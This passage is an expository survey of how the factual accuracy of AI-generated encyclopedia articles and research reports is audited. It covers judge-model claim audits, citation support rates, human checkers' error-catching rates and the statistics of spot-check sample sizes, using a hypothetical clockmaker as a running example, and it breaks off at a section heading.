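Adair also sees things in Grokipedia that Wikipedia could use. Wikipedia's article on him has no errors, but he thinks it dwells on trivial events, gives too little weight to important ones and includes no criticism of his work. Grokipedia adds content and context that Wikipedia often lacks, and he says AI is good at finding details "in the far corners of the internet" and at providing balance where an article needs it. An error count doesn't measure these benefits. A developer who wants training text with more in it than a record or a stub would generate the article for these additions.

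Generated articles also contain a lot of padding. Wikipedia covers Adair in 700 words and Grokipedia in 5,600. Elsewhere the difference is much smaller. Sanger counted 5,592 words in Wikipedia's article on him and 5,901 in Grokipedia's. In the 1,000 heavily edited pairs that Mehdizadeh and colleagues studied, Wikipedia's articles averaged 10,201 words and Grokipedia's 11,785. In these examples, the gap was largest where Wikipedia's article was short. MOG also expanded short Wikipedia articles many times over. If research models tend towards a standard length whatever the subject, they will pad most when writing about people like Ardley, about whom there is least to say.

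## What claim-by-claim audits have found

The usual way to check an article is a claim-by-claim audit. The auditor, now nearly always a judge model, splits the article into claims, looks for evidence on each one, gives it a verdict and adds up the results. Researchers have audited encyclopedia articles that models wrote from memory, short texts written from structured data, and long reports based on web searches. Writing each of these resembles part of what a research model does when it expands a record into a long article, but none of them is an article of that kind.

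### The procedure

*LLMPEDIA*, by Muhammed Saeed and Simon Razniewski, applies the method to encyclopedia articles. The judge model, GPT-4.1 nano, first extracts up to ten claims from an article. Each claim must name the subject and state a single fact, so "Ardley, a clockmaker from Ludlow, died in 1858" becomes three claims. The judge skips opinions and vague statements. It would probably skip the sentence calling Ardley's workshop among the busiest in the county, although inferences like that are often wrong.

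A program then searches for evidence using only the subject's name. It takes the full Wikipedia article if there is one. For a second check, it blocks Wikipedia and its copies and fetches up to three other pages, mainly from a list of 133 rated sites such as Britannica, government agencies and scientific publishers.

The judge compares each claim with this evidence and gives one of the three verdicts. Judge models tend to confuse a source that contradicts a claim with one that doesn't address it, so a script looks for phrases such as "does not mention" in the judge's explanation and changes those verdicts from refuted to unverifiable. It changed 2.3% of them.

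If an article has N claims, of which n_s are supported, n_r refuted and n_u unverifiable, then:

precision = n_s / (n_s + n_r)

true rate = n_s / N

false rate = n_r / N

unverifiable rate = n_u / N

If the judge finds 54 of the 80 claims about Ardley supported, 1 refuted and 25 unverifiable, the article's precision is 54/55, or 98%, and its true rate is 54/80, or about 68%. Precision ignores unverifiable claims, so an article with one supported claim and 79 unverifiable ones would score 100%. Readers can't interpret a claim that a generated corpus is "98% accurate" without knowing which of the two rates it uses.

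### A million articles written from memory

The project began with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model then wrote articles on the subjects it linked to, then on the subjects those linked to, and so on. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 wrote about 120,000 each. Smaller runs brought the total to about 1.3 million. OpenAI fees, including for the audit, came to about $3,500. The models had no record to start from and did no searching, so the results are most relevant to claims a research model recalls from its training.

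Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 articles at random from GPT-5-mini's million. Wikipedia had an article on 567 of the subjects. For these, the judge found 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% unverifiable. They also sampled by distance, meaning the number of links between a subject and Vannevar Bush:

| Links from the start | Articles checked | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
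| 1 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 168 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 111 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The 94% figure comes from only ten articles, but the decline continues steadily through the larger groups. About 96% of the subjects are at least four links out, so the lower half of the table covers most of the corpus.

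Wikipedia had nothing on the other 433 subjects in the random sample. The program found usable web pages for 311 of them, and the judge marked 57.6% of the claims about those subjects as supported, 0.6% as refuted and 41.8% as unverifiable. These rates exclude the remaining 122 subjects, which had no usable evidence.

The same team compared its method with Grokipedia on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily edited topics. When checked against Wikipedia, 86.0% of the claims that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory were supported and 0.8% were refuted, compared with 79.1% and 1.8% for Grokipedia. Against other web pages, the supported shares were closer, at 76.3% and 73.4%, but Grokipedia's refuted share was again more than twice as high.

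Surprisingly, GPT-5-mini, a small model with no sources, did better than Grokipedia, which seems to use them. One possible reason is that Grokipedia's articles were longer, averaging 7,376 words to GPT-5-mini's 2,016, and a longer article has more room for details that the evidence doesn't cover. Length could account for much of the difference in supported claims, but it is a less convincing explanation for the difference in refuted claims.

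### How much the audit could see

The judge in *LLMPEDIA* took at most ten claims from each article, regardless of length. In the comparison, that is one claim for every 200 words of GPT-5-mini's text and one for every 740 words of Grokipedia's. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found about 75 in-text citations in a typical research report of 1,500 to 4,000 words. In *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a test of research reports, people listed every claim in two reports and found 728. The *LLMPEDIA* prompt does not tell the judge which ten claims to choose. If the judge favours an article's opening, where the best-known facts usually are, the share of claims it rates as true will be too high for the article as a whole.

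The audit also covers few of the articles. The public version has 20,092 claims on 2,010 subjects, or roughly one article in 650.

One annotator checked 129 of the judge's verdicts, 99 based on Wikipedia and 30 on other web pages. In the Wikipedia group, the annotator agreed with 29 of 33 "supported" verdicts, 27 of 33 "refuted" and 31 of 33 "unverifiable". The annotator saw the judge's verdict along with the evidence, which may have encouraged agreement. The published figures also conflict. The annotator's own totals include only 24 refuted claims, fewer than the 27 "refuted" verdicts the annotator reportedly agreed with.

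The judge got four of 33 verdicts wrong. If its "supported" verdicts are wrong that often across the whole random sample, it has wrongly passed about 8% of all claims, far more than the 1.2% it refuted. An auditor can correct for a judge's error rate, but 33 verdicts are too few to do so precisely.

### Are unverifiable claims true?

Saeed and Razniewski interpret the unverifiable claims mostly as knowledge that the evidence doesn't cover. The refuted share doesn't exceed 2% at any distance, while the unverifiable share grows as Wikipedia covers fewer of the subjects. An example on the project's website fits this view. Of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia's article supported four and left six unverified. Other web pages supported five of those six.

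The low refuted share is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the judge can refute a claim only with a source that addresses the same point, and such sources are rare for obscure subjects. An invented detail may have nothing to contradict it, as Charlie Savage found with Grokipedia. The refuted share would therefore stay low whether the model was adding accurate details that Wikipedia lacks or inventing them.

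The table includes only subjects that Wikipedia covers, so Wikipedia's shrinking coverage doesn't directly explain the decline either. Wikipedia's articles on remote subjects are probably shorter and so confirm fewer claims, but a model probably knows less about those subjects too.

A preliminary test gives a slight reason to suspect hidden errors. In a much smaller run with the same model and settings, the team checked 500 articles and found only 6.0% of claims unverifiable, but 4.5% refuted. Refutations would rise if fuller evidence exposed mistakes. However, the articles closest to Vannevar Bush in the main audit also had good evidence, and at most 2% of their claims were refuted.

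The September 2026 demonstration paper for *LLMPEDIA* more cautiously describes the unverifiable claims as "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination" and acknowledges that the evidence is insufficient to determine which.

The estimated error rate in the random sample depends heavily on how many of the unverifiable claims are false. If they are false as often as the claims the judge could decide, about 1.7% of all claims in the sample are false. If half of them are false, about 16% of all claims are.

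Specialists with access to books and archives could find out how many unverifiable claims are wrong by checking a random sample. A museum could run an easier test on its own records by generating articles about people and objects whose full files are not online, auditing the articles against the web, and then checking the unverifiable claims against the files. The files would not resolve every claim, but they would give a first estimate of how many are wrong.

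### Text written from structured data

When a model writes only from a record, auditors can check its text against that record. Researchers call this task data-to-text generation, and they usually audit it by marking the exact words that are wrong and giving each marked passage, or span, an error category. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) used six categories in *LLMs as Span Annotators*: contradictory, not checkable, misleading, incoherent, repetitive and other.

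The first two correspond to refuted and unverifiable, but "misleading" has no counterpart among the three verdicts. If an article said that Ardley "finally completed a clock in 1824", the date would match his record, but "finally" would suggest a delay that isn't in the record.

Kasner and colleagues had six models and a group of paid crowdworkers, who had passed a qualifying test, mark errors in 1,200 weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. The best models agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as two people agreed with each other, but agreement was low in both cases. The researchers then reviewed a sample of the marks. They judged 45% of the human marks and about half of the model marks fully correct, though some of the model marks came from a separate task on propaganda. Even the model marks they accepted overlapped little with the human ones, so the models and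 the crowdworkers were mostly finding different errors.

The models were far cheaper, at $3.60 per 1,000 texts for OpenAI's o3-mini compared with about $500 for crowdworkers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but the low human scores suggest that the task itself is hard.

Error rates vary with the length of the record. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to count errors in five types of text. On short Wikidata records, GPT-4.1 made 0.12 errors per text, or about one in every eight texts. The open model Qwen3-32B made 0.45, which fell to 0.09 after training on 40,000 pairs of data and text. On weather records, which were about 27 times as long, GPT-4.1 made 0.76 errors per forecast and Qwen3-32B without that training made 2.53.

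These results suggest that a model can turn a thin record into a few faithful sentences. They are much weaker evidence about a research model's article, because most of it would be "not checkable" against the record. Human annotators in the study also agreed much less about which facts were "not checkable" or "misleading" than about which were incorrect, where their agreement was 0.81 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

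Automatic detectors are better at detecting that a text contains an error than at locating it. In *SOPO*, Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to mark unsupported spans of text and tested it on data-to-text output, among other tasks. Its F1 score, which combines the share of marked text that is wrong with the share of wrong text that is marked, was 66 out of 100, compared with 45.7 for GPT-5. GPT-5 marked 73.5% of the wrong text, but two-thirds of what it marked contained no error. The small model scored 92 on the simpler task of judging whether a text contained any error.

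A developer could use such a detector to discard faulty short texts. It would be less useful for long articles, because most contain an error. If 2% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, about 80% of articles with 80 claims have at least one error. The developer would have to discard most of the corpus or find and repair the errors.

### Reports with citations

The simplest way to audit a research model's report is to open each cited page and check whether it supports the sentence that cites it, but this misses sentences without citations. In the reports that Han and colleagues examined, only 62.5% of the claims that had a source somewhere in the report had their own citation marker.

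DEER checks more claims by tracing each uncited claim to the earlier sentences it depends on and using their citations. In the paper's example, one sentence cites a source for the claim that a type of solar cell has passed 45% efficiency. The next sentence attributes the gain to layers of different materials without a citation, so DEER checks it against the same source. With tracing, the audit covers about 91% of the claims that have a source. A wrongly traced citation does little harm because the judge still has to find support in the cited page. At worst, the judge marks a sound claim as unsupported.

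DEER does not check claims for which it can find no source, such as the paper's example that new solar panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. Claims of this sort most need checking, and an independent search like the one in *LLMPEDIA* would at least look for evidence on them. Citation checks also cannot be used on reports without citations. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), 68% of the reports by Perplexity's Sonar research model had no citations left after the model reflected on and revised its draft.

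Where citations exist, the sources are usually real. Software can also catch most fakes. A tool described in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) found 97.1% of 957 fabricated references from rejected conference papers. Whether a real source supports the claim is a harder problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested research reports by 14 models. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

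Cited pages supported a smaller share of the models' claims when the models could do more research. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls, such as a search or opening a page, the cited pages supported 79% of its claims. With up to 150 calls, they supported 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues think the models lose track of which fact came from which page. The scoring may exaggerate the decline, though, because the judge compares a claim with each cited page separately. A claim that combines facts from two pages can therefore fail against both, and longer searches probably produce more such claims.

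*MagTrace* (2026), a narrower test, found instead that citations improved with more research. It asks models for the magnetic properties of materials and scores whether the papers they cite exist, are eligible and support the answer. The score was 0.43 when the model worked from memory, 0.81 with a single search and 0.87 for a full research agent. A single abstract can often answer such a question, which may be why the extra research didn't lower the score.

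Support rates also depend on how an audit treats partial support. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), three models answered biomedical questions with 4,649 citations to real papers and trials. The cited source fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. The other 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. Counting partial support as support would raise the rate from 37.4% to 84.1%.

Some unsupported sentences result from missing or incomplete citations rather than invention. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems in which several models pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report arose in the component that assembles it. About 31% of that component's errors were hallucinations. In the rest, the sentence matched the notes but its citations were missing or incomplete,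 or the notes themselves had no citations.

In all three systems, at most 15% of sentences in single-page summaries contained errors. When AI-Q summarised several pages at once, 62% did. These rates are approximate, since the judge model matched human verdicts on only 76% of 50 test sentences. Researchers at the phone maker Oppo also found errors in an older study of about 1,000 reports, and attributed nearly 20% of those errors to invented content, according to The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*.

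It therefore makes sense to judge citations and truth separately, as the audit prompt in *CompareDR* (2026) does. One verdict covers whether the cited source supports the claim, and the other covers whether any available evidence does. The remark about painted clock dials in Ardley's article would be rated uncited but true.

### Why an audit of one model does not cover another

The three models in *LLMPEDIA* started from the same subject and followed the same instructions. In samples of 1,000 articles from each, the judge marked 78.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims as supported, 77.6% of DeepSeek's and 64.5% of Llama's. In the preliminary test of 500 articles, letting GPT-5-mini reason slightly longer raised the share of refuted claims from 4.5% to 8.2%, apparently because the model added more speculative detail.

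Models also differ in what they do when they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and measures how often they guess instead of declining, among the questions they don't answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of these at maximum effort, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4%, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

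A model that guesses often may still make few errors overall if it knows a lot, and a research model can search before it guesses. But if Ardley's article called for ten facts that a model did not know and that were not on the web, the model would invent about six of them if it guessed 59% of the time, and usually none if it guessed 4% of the time. A developer who switches models partway through a corpus therefore needs to audit each part separately.

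## How well people catch errors in generated reports

Judge models now do most of the checking of individual claims, but developers still rely on people to validate the judges, write answer keys and do spot checks. They assume that a knowledgeable person who looks into a claim will usually reach the right verdict. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by having specialists check research models' reports on the specialists' own subjects. Working alone, the specialists correctly judged 60.8% of the claims whose answers the researchers already knew.

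### The DeepFact experiment

The specialists were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area they checked. Huang and colleagues chose students over professors because senior researchers in a pilot were often less alert to fine details.

Each student wrote six research questions that required combining several sources. Research models from OpenAI and Google, and an open system built on Qwen-32B, wrote the reports. The student picked the three reports they felt most confident checking, one from each system. The test covered 15 reports, which implies only five students. The students earned about $30 an hour and knew that full payment depended on passing a hidden test.

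A report can contain hundreds of claims, so the researchers sampled about 40 from each, favouring those that were central to the report's argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. Among these they hid claims with known answers, aiming for a quarter of the items, with one supported claim for every four unsupported ones. The final set had 143 known-answer claims, 120 of them planted errors.

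The supported claims were narrow, cited statements, such as a single statistic, that a model and then a person had checked against the source. The researchers made the unsupported claims by altering real sentences from the reports. They only had to confirm that each change made the sentence wrong, which takes much less expertise than checking a claim from scratch. They based the changes on 22 types of error, most of which they had seen in a pilot study of real reports. They grouped these types by the stage of research at which the errors arise.

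| Stage | Typical errors | Example of a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | An invented source, a finding credited to the wrong paper, contrary evidence left out | Two papers on antibiotic resistance in soil swap findings |
| Analysis | A distorted number, a correlation presented as a cause, results of separate studies blended | A resistance gene in about one bacterial cell per 1,000 becomes one in 300 |
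| Generalisation | A conclusion that is too broad, a missing qualifier, certainty based on one small study | Perseverance goes from one influence on language learners' listening scores to the main one |

About a month after the experiment, the researchers showed the students the known-answer claims and explained how they had made them. The students agreed with 99.3% of the answers, so a faulty answer key can't explain the low score.

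### What an accuracy of 60.8% means

The students gave the right verdict on 87 of the 143 claims (61%). Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 84% of the claims were wrong. In a corpus where only 2% of claims are wrong, a checker who accepted everything would score 98% and catch no errors. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a checker unless the mix of true and false claims is also known.

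The share of errors caught is the more useful figure, and the published totals put it between 53% and 73%. The students caught 64 of the 120 planted errors if they judged all 23 supported claims correctly, and 87 if they got all 23 wrong. Either way, specialists who knew the subject and expected a test missed at least a quarter of the errors.

It is unclear whether errors that models make on their own would be easier or harder to catch than planted ones. The researchers designed the planted errors to look plausible, and a sentence that swaps the findings of two related papers reads normally. But a planted error changes only one sentence, and the report may give the correct fact elsewhere, while a model that misunderstood a source may repeat the mistake throughout. In two of the three published examples, the altered sentence had lost its link to a source, which could have made it more suspicious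 or harder to check.

The students eventually judged 27% of the claims without planted errors to be unsupported. The researchers had deliberately sampled doubtful claims, so this figure is not the error rate of the reports.

### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues then had the students review their verdicts with help from verification agents, which are models that search for evidence on a claim and return a verdict with reasons. They call this procedure audit-then-score. One claim, from a report on HIV prevention, was that the PILLAR trial found in 2024 that 75% of American participants preferred an injectable drug to daily pills. The report cited a press release from ViiV Healthcare, the drug's maker.

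In round 0, the student judges the claim alone. Suppose the student marks it supported because the trial is real and other studies have reported similar preferences. In round 1, an agent receives the claim and the whole report and reaches its own verdict. The label stays if the agent agrees with the student. Otherwise, the agent submits a new verdict with its reasons. In this case, it could point out that the press release is about two other studies and mentions neither PILLAR nor the 75%.

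The student now acts as an auditor, comparing these reasons with the existing ones and accepting the change only if the new reasons are stronger. An accepted verdict replaces the old label. The researchers score the agent only after this step, because scoring it earlier would count a correct objection as an error. A stronger agent challenges the revised labels in the next round.

The published verdict on the PILLAR claim is "contradictory", DeepFact's term for refuted, partly because the trial was not due to finish until December 2025 and so could not have had final results in 2024. But unfinished trials often publish interim results, so "inconclusive", the equivalent of unverifiable, might have been the safer verdict. The choice doesn't affect the scores, since both verdicts count as unsupported, but the example shows that a detailed explanation can persuade people to accept a stronger verdict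 than the evidence justifies.

The four rounds consisted of one without help and three audits:

| Round | Agent | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on known-answer claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | About 86% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

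The biggest improvement came in the first audit, with the weakest agent. The audits took little effort compared with the initial check, because the students mainly reviewed disputes. Accuracy still reached 85.3% in a replay of the data in which the students reviewed only a random half of the disputes in each round.

The agents may not account for all of the gain. By round 3 the students had seen some claims several times and knew the literature better, and no comparison group rechecked its verdicts without an agent. The agents also improved from round to round, so the effect of practice can't be separated from the effect of better evidence. Huang and colleagues interpret the result as showing that people are better at auditing claims than at labelling them for the first time. It shows more directly that people do better with a second opinion and its evidence than without them.

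### Whether people defer to the agent

A published breakdown of the known-answer claims, with totals that match round 1, suggests that the students didn't simply adopt whatever the agent proposed. On 40 claims the student was wrong and the agent right, and the student switched to the right verdict on 32 of them. On another 23 claims the student was right and the agent wrong, and the student kept the right verdict on 19. Always following the agent would have produced an accuracy of 72.7%, compared with the students' 80.4%.

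Audit-then-score is weak at catching errors that the student and the agent share, because it depends on disagreement between them. Both were wrong on 16 claims, and all 16 stayed wrong. For example, if both misidentify a bankrupt maltster as the clockmaker Thomas Ardley, there is no disagreement to prompt a check.

The students did not know how good each agent was, and the researchers had warned them that the agents made errors and that some of the students' own earlier verdicts were wrong. People who use a well-known product may be less sceptical. No such breakdown exists for the stronger agents in rounds 2 and 3, whose mistakes were probably fewer but more convincing.

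Deference was much clearer in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). In that experiment, 162 members of the public judged answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had a model's explanation of the answer. The last column below is calculated from the published averages.

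| Help available | Seconds per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. But people who read the model's explanations accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, more than twice the share in the full-article group. They made up for it by rejecting fewer correct answers. They were as confident as the other groups.

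The explanations were biased by design, because the prompt told the model to justify each answer. The same model had written the answers, although the researchers told participants that a different AI would check them. DeepFact's agents instead raised objections, and the students could compare two sets of reasons. A tool that explains why a claim is right probably encourages more deference than one that looks for faults. The retrieved paragraphs saved time without this effect, but people tended to do best with the full text when answers summarised several parts of an article.

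The averages imply that the full-article group also rejected about 9% of the correct answers. If the same people checked 1,000 claims of which 20 were wrong, they would catch about 15 errors and reject about 90 correct claims. A developer who relied on their verdicts would estimate an error rate of about 10% instead of the true 2%. People might reject fewer claims once they noticed that errors were rare, but then they would probably miss more of the errors.

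### How long a proper check takes

Checking the 80 claims in the invented article on Ardley would take about an hour at 46 seconds each, assuming somebody had already given the checker the right source for each claim. The students in DeepFact had to search the literature, and a hard claim could take hours. Building the benchmark of 944 claims, including a set that the researchers checked themselves, took more than 400 hours of expert work. That is about 25 minutes per claim over all rounds, or 34 hours for an article with 80 claims. Claims about a clockmaker may be simpler than claims about control theory, but the records needed to check them may exist only in an archive.

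Annotators in the DeepFact pilot also lost attention as they worked through a report, checking the first claims carefully and later ones less reliably. Adding a second annotator helped less than expected, because one with even a slightly different specialism often deferred to the first. This increased their agreement but not their accuracy. Agreement between checkers is therefore weak evidence of accuracy if they can see each other's verdicts.

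People may check less in ordinary work than in an experiment. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI drafts of replies to patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, and at least 13 physicians missed each one. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

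In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried a tool for reviewing scientific literature said they would trust its summaries without further human checking. Fluent prose may contribute to this trust, but its effect is unknown because none of the studies in this section varied writing quality while keeping the facts the same.

### Wiki Education's review

Wiki Education, which trains students and other newcomers to write for Wikipedia, found similar problems in real articles. It brings in about 19% of new active editors on the English edition, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). After ChatGPT launched in 2022, its staff spot-checked newcomers' work, mainly to see whether the cited sources existed.

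In 2025, Wiki Education ran Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, on the 3,078 new articles its participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, and about half the staff spent a month reviewing them. Only 7% of the flagged articles had invented sources, fewer than the staff expected. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

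Of these articles, 93% would have passed a check for invented sources. The staff reported that most of the edits they later removed had looked acceptable at a glance. They concluded that verifying such text takes far longer than researching and writing the article themselves.

These figures describe text that students are suspected of generating with chatbots, not the output of research models, which normally open sources before citing them. Wiki Education counted articles instead of claims and did not publish the same check for articles that Pangram had not flagged. Human-written articles contain unsupported citations too. WikiCrow's blind test found them in about a quarter of the statements from Wikipedia's gene articles. But a fault in nearly every cited sentence is much worse. The sentences may still be true, since the information may appear in another source.

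Wiki Education has since changed how it checks. When Pangram flags a passage, the participant must quote the source paragraph that supports each claim before the text can return to Wikipedia (*Generative AI and Wikipedia*, 2026). This is slow, but it requires more than confirming that a link works. A developer could require the same of spot checkers.

### Errors that a quick check misses

Citations that don't support their sentences go unnoticed because many readers never open them. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake reference.

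Checking a claim against its cited source can miss an error that the source itself contains. One DeepFact report said that researchers had proposed training special models to score long texts. The cited paper said the same, but it misdescribed an earlier study, which had only used existing models as judges. DeepFact's agent accepted the claim, and the human expert caught the mistake by checking the earlier study.

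A missing qualifier is easy to overlook because the rest of the sentence matches its source. For example, a local history might say that Ardley "probably" made the clock in a Shrewsbury church, while the generated article says that he made it. Checkers can catch this if their instructions require every part of a claim to have support. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) gave 15 researchers that rule and compared their verdicts with a judge model's. The researchers and the judge agreed on 69% of claims. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge rated the claim fully supported and the researchers did not. Some of the disagreement came from one system whose claims were hard to interpret.

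When an article merges two people into one, as Grokipedia did with two people named Bill Adair, the error can pass even a careful check of each sentence. To notice it, a checker has to compare the article's sources with each other, which people would rarely do when spot-checking single claims from many articles. DeepFact's error types include swapping similar terms and blending different studies, but not merging two people.

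Omissions are hard to catch because they leave no sentence to check. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians who compared AI summaries with the original texts found 50.4% of the important omissions. When a tool also flagged possible gaps, the clinicians and the tool together identified 79.0%. The clinicians themselves found only 60.3%, and with so few people, that increase could be chance.

Judge models have particular trouble with omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave judges pairs of medical notes in which one note contained a planted error. Depending on the design, the judges scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it had an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Chance would be 50%. People may not share this weakness, since the physicians who edited AI drafts caught omissions about as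 often as other errors, though they caught few of either.

Fox and colleagues improved detection by having a model list the facts in the consultation, then look for each one in the note. But their most sensitive method still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. The eight fields of Ardley's record would provide a short list of this kind for his article. A checker could use it to notice that the article left out his master, Josiah Venn, but not that it left out an important event recorded only in a newspaper.

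## How much a spot check of a given size can show

Suppose a developer generates 100,000 articles of about 80 claims each, or 8 million claims in all, and human checkers find no errors in a sample of 150 claims. The corpus could still have an error rate as high as 2%, or 160,000 false claims. That limit holds only if the developer drew every claim independently and the checkers made no mistakes, and real spot checks rarely meet either condition.

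### No errors in 150 claims

If a share p of all claims is false, the chance that n independently drawn claims are all true is (1 − p)^n. For 150 claims, this is 22% when the error rate is 1% and just under 5% when it is 2%. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a spot check of 150 claims finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1.98%. For n claims, the bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests in which a model produced no harmful answers.

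| Claims checked, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate | False claims this allows in 8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.98% | 158,000 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 80,000 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 16,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8,000 |

The size of the corpus hardly affects the bound as long as the sample is a small part of it. One error in the 150 claims would raise the bound to 3.1%. A developer who corrects the errors in one sample and then draws new samples until one is clean can't use the formula, because at an error rate of 1%, at least one of three samples of 150 claims would be clean more than half the time.

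A clean sample is also more useful for ruling out high error rates than for distinguishing between low ones. Kaur compares how likely a clean sample is under two possible error rates. A clean sample of 150 is 4.6 times as likely at an error rate of 1% as at 2%, but only 1.08 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

The textbook confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails here. With no errors in the sample, both the estimate and its standard error are zero, which would imply certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such intervals for samples smaller than a few hundred. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies them in large samples.)

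### Fifteen claims from each of ten articles

Checkers save time by taking many claims from the same article, but errors within an article tend to occur together. If a model has confused the clockmaker Thomas Ardley with a maltster, several claims in his article will be wrong for the same reason. The within-article correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 if an error in one claim makes errors in the article's other claims no more or less likely, and 1 if each article's claims are all true or all false.

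With m claims from each article, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) credits to the statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 15 claims from each of 10 articles and a correlation of 0.2 between claims in the same article, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8. The 150 claims are then worth about as much as 150/3.8, or 39, independent ones. Using 39 in the formula for a clean sample raises the bound to about 7%, or nearly 600,000 false claims. The new bound is approximate, but a positive correlation certainly raises it.

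The true correlation between claims in the same article varies with the kind of error. *LLMPEDIA* reports how much its verdicts vary between articles, which allows a rough estimate. In GPT-5-mini's articles on heavily edited topics, the average share of refuted claims was 0.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. If each article supplied ten independent claims, the standard deviation would be only about 2.8 points. The difference implies a correlation of about 0.08, and the same calculation for Grokipedia gives about 0.15. For supported claims, the correlations are about 0.66 and 0.57, probably because some subjects have far better evidence than others. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore slightly cautious for refuted claims, but much too low if the developer counts every unsupported claim as an error.

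A developer can also estimate the effect of clustering from the sample itself. The formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for each pair of results from the same group. If the sample has no errors, every term is zero. Even if it has errors, a sample of ten articles is too small because, according to *GYROval*, methods of this kind tend to understate uncertainty with fewer than about 50 groups.

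### Errors that checkers miss

The bounds so far assume that the checkers catch every error. If they catch only a share s of errors, a clean sample limits only the errors they can detect, so the bound must be divided by s to cover all errors. At s = 60%, a realistic rate that falls within the range estimated for the DeepFact specialists, the 2% bound becomes 3.3%, or about 264,000 false claims. At the same rate, the bound from the ten-article sample would be about 12%.

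The correction assumes that checkers are equally likely to miss every error in the corpus. If they never notice mistaken identities, finding no errors in even a very large sample puts no limit on how common such errors are.

Unverifiable claims cause a similar problem. Checkers might be unable to settle 45 of the 150 claims, about the same share as in *LLMPEDIA*'s random sample, and find the other 105 correct. The upper bound on the error rate would then be 2.8% for the kind of claims they can settle, and the check would give no bound for the rest.

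### How many articles contain an error

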